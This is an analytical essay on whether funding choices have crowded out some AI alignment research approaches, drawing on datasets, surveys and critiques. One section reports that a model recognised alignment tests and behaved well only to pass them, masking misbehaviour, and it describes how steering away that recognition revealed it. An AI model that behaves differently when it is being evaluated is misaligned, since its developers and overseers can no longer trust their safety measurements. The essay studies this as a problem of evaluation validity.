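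Sparse autoencoders are also a weak example of metric lock-in, because researchers had described the pig-and-mammal problem by 2024 and several groups were testing alternatives by early 2025. DeepMind's researchers work for a company, so they may have found it easier to change course than a team whose next grant depended on the old scores.

Google DeepMind continued to build sparse autoencoders after it stopped relying on the measure. Nine months after its team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, the company released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools with more than a trillion trained parameters in total. The collection uses the Matryoshka technique, which the company recommends for finding more useful concepts.

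### Models that recognise tests

A measure that works for one model can also fail for the next. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model recognised a test. They took the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model repeated the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would isolate such patterns more cleanly.

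The true rate could be higher than 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. But it could also be lower, because interfering with a model's activity can itself cause bad behaviour. One way to check for this is to subtract random patterns of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of situations when it sees no sign of a test, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

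q(1 − r).

If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, an older model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time and recognises 20 per cent of tests will have a measured misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent. A newer model that misbehaves 15 per cent of the time but recognises 80 per cent of tests will have a measured rate of 3 per cent, so it will look much safer even though it misbehaves more often.

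This can happen without anyone optimising the score. A model might learn to recognise tests because its developer trained it on similar ones, or because it gets better at understanding its situation. The 0 per cent result is therefore strong evidence that the measure failed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had trained the model to pass, let alone that a funder was involved.

The hypothetical deception programme would face this problem as soon as it used new models. Its staged conversations might look artificial to a more capable model, which would then lie less during the test than in ordinary use.

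An alignment benchmark may need validating again for each new generation of models, because models may behave differently when they are being tested. Blood cells don't behave differently when they are part of a trial, so cancer researchers can keep using a blood-cell count for years after validating it. A funder who pays for an alignment benchmark should also set aside money to keep checking it.

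## Have neglected approaches been crowded out?

Tests of AI models need constant updating, but they are easy to fund because they produce results quickly. Critics say that this work has drawn money and people away from harder questions, especially the theory of how to align an AI system more capable than people. Some also consider interpretability or research with human participants neglected. It is easy to show that an approach is small, but it takes much better evidence to show that this is because a funder supported something else.

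### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth, who favours theoretical approaches, thinks most researchers choose problems they can make progress on instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

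His main explanation is a story about two graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when somebody has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance work. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work will help humanity survive.

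This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers try a hard problem and 50 try an easier one. Each year, 30 per cent of those still working on the hard problem and 80 per cent of those on the easier one have results to show, and the rest leave. After two years, four or five people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easier one. The hard problem's share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, although no funder preferred the easier problem.

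However, this kind of selection isn't by itself crowding out, because Alice would have stopped even if Bob had never received a grant. It becomes crowding out only if Bob's renewals use up money that would have paid for Alice's successors, or if his visible success attracts newcomers who would otherwise have joined her.

Wentworth also thinks many people avoid the hard problems before any funder gets involved. They glimpse the central difficulty, see no way to start, turn to something easier, and then find reasons to justify the choice. He blames this mainly on recruitment through university clubs, whose members he thinks rarely have the technical knowledge to make progress. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a largely separate community. Outsiders published more papers after eminent biologists died, which gives some reason to think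 that separation could help newcomers, though alignment is a much younger field.

Wentworth assumed that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, and referred sceptics to earlier essays. Many readers didn't accept this assumption. One later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible prioritisation, since an important problem is a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it.

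Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano once listed 27 points on which he differed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. If most theorists are wrong about what matters, a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend ten years on an irrelevant problem. This is a serious difficulty for Wentworth's proposal, because a funder would have to know which hard problems deserve such persistence.

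Other critics argued from the history of neural networks that work that looks superficial can turn out to be on the right path. For years, sceptics said that larger networks only imitated language better and brought nobody closer to real understanding, but that view became much harder to defend as the networks improved. Wentworth replied that alignment work should be judged by whether it will still apply once AI systems and other methods have changed. He thought interpretability might meet this test, given enough time, so he wasn't dismissing all experimental work.

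His account of recruitment was less accurate. MATS, a research training programme, replied that only about a fifth of its recent participants had been undergraduates and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. But his account of selection doesn't depend on people's backgrounds. One junior researcher responded that they would have stopped pursuing publications sooner if they hadn't depended on short grants that required visible progress. This is only one person's testimony, but it describes a funder's requirement changing what someone worked on.

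### Counting events, grants and papers

A dataset from July 2026 compares funding with research more systematically. It records 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Its 79 itemised grants total about $764 million. It also counts papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

Evaluations received about $97 million of the grant money, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received only about $1 million, although the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The dataset's compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants, based on the average number of papers per dollar across all directions.

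These figures seem to show that funders favoured evaluations and starved interpretability. But the $97 million is mostly something other than research grants.

| Source of the money for evaluations | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute (five-year budget) | $36.5m |
| Australia's AI safety institute (four-year budget) | $19.7m |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0m |
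| EU AI Office | $9.8m |
| AI Safety Fund (backed by AI companies) | $9.2m |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5m |

The four government bodies account for 79 per cent of the total. Most of this money pays for running public institutions, and an interpretability group couldn't have applied for it. The compiler also classed the first £100 million for the UK's institute as field-building, even though testing models was an important part of its work. Moving that sum to evaluations would more than double the evaluations total.

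The dataset's figure of $1 million for interpretability grants is almost certainly far too low. Open Philanthropy named six recipients from its 2021 call for work on deep learning who worked on interpretability. If they received average awards, they got about $3.6 million from that call alone. The dataset also counts investment separately from grants, so the figure leaves out the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. If the true total for grants were $10 million, the factor of 37 would fall to about four.

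Grant data also omit company spending, which is an even larger gap. The paper count includes work by interpretability researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the grant totals don't include those researchers' salaries. A philanthropic funder may give little to interpretability because companies already support it.

The dataset's broader claim that governments overtook philanthropies around 2023 has a similar problem. The government funding it records totals about $339 million over all years. Coefficient Giving reports a higher figure for 2025 alone, but the dataset has no annual total from Coefficient after 2024.

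Paper counts depend heavily on the choice of keywords. The compiler first included "interpretability" as a standalone search term, which caught a lot of ordinary machine-learning research. Dropping it and keeping narrower terms cut the count severalfold. In a separate search that counted each paper once, safety papers as a whole grew by a factor of 10.9, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability papers grew slightly more slowly, by a factor of 9.5.

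A topic can also disappear from a list like this because it succeeded. The dataset has no events after 2017 for reward modelling, which trains AI systems on a learned measure of people's preferences. Yet the number of papers on reward models and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as developers made these methods a standard part of training chatbots.

### The year evaluations took 68 per cent

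An October 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's public grants found that 68 per cent of its technical safety funding that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarking. That is roughly $19 million of the about $28 million in technical safety grants that the database listed for 2024.

This also shows how incomplete the 2026 dataset is, since it has only $1.5 million in evaluation grants from Open Philanthropy for all years.

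Most of the $19 million probably came from the $25 million awarded under the call for benchmarks of AI agents, and that call excluded tests of alignment. Open Philanthropy therefore spent most of its recorded technical safety money on measuring how urgent the problem is, and much less on solving it. But a single call can make up most of a year's grants without reflecting a lasting preference.

The percentage also depends on which grants are in the database. Open Philanthropy has said it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024, not the $28 million in the database. Evaluations received 38 per cent of the larger total if none of the missing $22 million went to them, and 82 per cent if all of it did.

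Since then, funding has grown and the list of topics has lengthened. Most of the research areas in the 2025 call were outside evaluations, and the team responsible for it made over $150 million in grants that year. Even if evaluations had received twice as much as in 2024, they would have accounted for only a quarter of that sum. The UK's Alignment Project has added grants for economists, mathematicians and others whom the 2024 figures would not have included.

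The 68 per cent figure is good evidence that evaluations dominated one funder's recorded grants for most of one year, but it is poor evidence about the field today. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so the share evaluations now receive is unknown.

### What specialists would fund

Spending a large share of funding on evaluations could be justified if they are the best use of the money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

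Respondents rated only areas they knew. They rated their agreement, from one to five, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas with enough responses.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
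|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
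| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

Most of the top-ranked approaches involve evaluations or monitoring, so the specialists broadly agreed with the funders. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still underfunded.

Eliciting latent knowledge, which Alice failed to solve, fits Wentworth's argument well. Specialists thought it more important than two of the fifteen areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed as most promising, but it came 39th because the specialists doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is a central topic in agent foundations, but it fits less well. Specialists gave it lower scores for importance as well as tractability, so difficulty wasn't their only reservation.

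O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of tractability counts against theory. An approach that needs ten years is likely to score badly when the question covers only two years. They list several areas that specialists considered important but unlikely to advance on this budget, and suggest larger, longer programmes for them. One of these areas is protecting the files that contain a trained model. That work has little to do with theory, so the problem of short grants extends well beyond agent foundations.

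The exact ranks mean very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it five. If one of them had given it three, the area would have dropped to sixth. The averages also hide disagreement, which was especially strong over analysing features and circuits. Some specialists valued that work highly, so it would get more money than its rank suggests if a funder let each specialist direct part of a budget.

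The specialists are also not fully independent of the funders. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and researchers write more papers in areas that have funding. Somebody who wanted to work on agent foundations but took a job in evaluations would now count as a specialist in evaluations. The survey can show that specialists' opinions match funding, but funding may have helped form those opinions.

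### Research that needs human participants

Researchers often use automated benchmarks or simulated users to study whether AI systems mislead or weaken the people who use them, even though this is partly a question about people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about this and interviewed 17 of them.

In every discipline that Bo and colleagues compared, researchers rated studies with human participants as more useful than their own use of them would suggest. This gap is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because it compares how useful researchers think a method is with how often they use it. A researcher may consider large field experiments extremely useful but need only one every five years.

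Among the reported obstacles, rated from zero (no impact) to four, lack of time averaged 2.6, funding 2.3 and access to participants 1.8. Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2. One interviewee had fully planned a neuroscience experiment on how people work with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, the experiment costs as much as 300 computational papers, so anyone who judges productivity by counting papers would favor the computational work.

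Funders can't remove all these obstacles. Several interviewees said that their advisers or institutions discouraged research with people or saw little value in it. One doctoral student planned to work on such questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Funders usually worry about the opposite, ordinary AI research relabelled as alignment work. Technical researchers also favoured human studies less than social scientists did. They had some legitimate reasons, since AI models can change before a long study ends and some existing experiments were badly designed.

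The sample probably overstates interest in these methods. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI and didn't pay participants, many of whom were already involved in research with people. Still, more researchers would probably run such studies if they had the money and time.

If human experiments are neglected, they have not necessarily been crowded out. Nobody in the study showed that a funder had moved money from human experiments to benchmarks. The closest case is a researcher who ran large human studies and told an interviewee that he wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months. He was attracted by their speed, which doesn't depend on who funds the work.

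### Why agent foundations faded

Agent foundations is the best candidate for an approach that was crowded out. In the 2026 dataset, research on foundations and strategy accounts for six of the nine events between 2005 and 2013 (67 per cent), but only about five of the 82 from 2024 onwards (6 per cent). Over that time the rest of the field grew, and the compiler also collected recent events in much more detail.

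Keyword counts can't show a decline either, because "agent foundations" is a newer term than the research it describes. A search for the term could easily miss MIRI's early papers on logical uncertainty, for example. The clearest sign of decline is that MIRI, which had developed and promoted the agenda, shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Four explanations are plausible.

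The idea that funders withdrew their money doesn't fit the timing very well. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research in 2016 but greatly increased its support for MIRI the next year. MIRI later seems to have left technical research because it changed its mission, not because it ran out of money. The dataset also shows more grant money for agent foundations than the papers on that subject would predict, though this comparison is no more reliable than the one for interpretability.

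Funders made it harder for newcomers to start work on neglected approaches. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call excluded most agent foundations research, and its 2025 call set a high bar for new conceptual approaches. ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still supported some theorists. But as Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, increased its budget, little of the new money was open to them.

The theoretical results were weak. Most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by them in 2016, and theorists still have few ways to show that an elegant result will help with a real AI system. Supporters reply, correctly, that important theories can take many years to produce anything publishable, but this doesn't help a funder distinguish a theory that needs another five years from one that will never work.

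The weakness may also have been MIRI's more than the topic's. A researcher whom MIRI once supported still thinks the broad goals of agent foundations are essential, but says MIRI was too insular and paid too little attention to earlier research. According to the researcher, when MIRI lost hope, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. If people equate an approach with one group, a field can abandon it without any funder changing its mind.

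Early work on agent foundations didn't assume that advanced AI would be a large neural network. Once deep learning's success made that seem likely, experiments on neural networks looked much more relevant. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in aligning these systems will probably come the same way. It raises this objection even to Christiano's more recent mathematical research.

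This argument has a gap. Researchers can usually see whether a trick made a model more capable, because the model scores better, but they may not be able to see whether it made the model honest, since a model that recognises a test can behave well only while the test lasts. Experiments have advanced alignment too, but their success in making AI more capable doesn't guarantee that they will be enough for alignment. Still, the argument fits the dates as an explanation of what researchers did. The dataset has fewer agent foundations events after 2021, as large language models were becoming the field's main subject.

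**Researchers changed their minds.** The success of deep learning gave them a reason to, so the two explanations are hard to separate. One critic of Wentworth called the delay in moving from theory to experiments the community's biggest intellectual failure. In the specialist survey, the ten or eleven people who felt able to rate decision theory and embedded agency weren't very enthusiastic about either, which offers some support for this explanation. But respondents chose broad categories before rating the areas within them, so some of these raters may have known neighbouring subjects better than these two.

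The success of deep learning probably did the most to change researchers' and funders' opinions, and disappointing results made it easier to leave theoretical work. Funding seems to have followed this change more than it caused it. Open Philanthropy's later calls for proposals reinforced the decline of theoretical work, because young theorists who disagreed with the new consensus had fewer places to apply.

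An analyst could test this by listing everyone who published on agent foundations before 2020 and recording when they left the topic and when their grants ended. If most left only after their grants ended, funders probably mattered more than this account suggests. If many left while they still had grants, as MIRI seems to have done, they had probably changed their minds about the topic.

### Money, people or attention

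Of the three losses an approach can suffer, loss of money is the least supported by evidence. There is no documented case of a funder closing an alignment theory programme to pay for evaluations or experiments. Total funding has also grown so much that a smaller share for theory needn't mean less money. One critic suggests that Open Philanthropy's size led other donors to think technical research was already covered, so they left gaps unfilled. This could easily happen in a field with one dominant funder, but the critic doesn't name a donor who made that mistake.

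The case that neglected approaches have lost people is somewhat better. The same critic describes promising researchers who would prefer to work on theory but do experimental work they consider unimportant, because that is where the jobs are, and says two of them had more or less burned out as a result. This is crowding out in the proper sense, since they gave up work they preferred for work somebody would pay for. But the account is second-hand, comes from a supporter of theoretical work, and gives no idea how many people made this choice. AI companies also offer many of the experimental jobs, so philanthropic funders are only partly responsible for drawing researchers to them.

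Attention has probably shifted away from these approaches too. BlueDot Impact, whose courses introduce many newcomers to AI safety, had dropped its module on agent foundations by late 2024, according to another critic. Students who never hear of a topic are unlikely to apply for money to study it. The change would suggest funders' influence if BlueDot made it because there were few jobs in the area, but not if its staff thought the material had become less useful.

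The evidence weakly supports the claim that agent foundations has lost newcomers and attention because funders and companies paid for other work. It doesn't support the same claim about interpretability, which has grown almost as fast as the rest of the field. Research with human participants seems to be held back mostly by its cost and academic habits.

Training programmes could gather better evidence with little effort. Before showing applicants a list of projects, they could ask which topic each would choose if all topics offered the same pay and job prospects. A year later, they could check what those people were working on. If many who had chosen theory were running evaluations, and few had moved the other way, the available jobs would be a likely reason.
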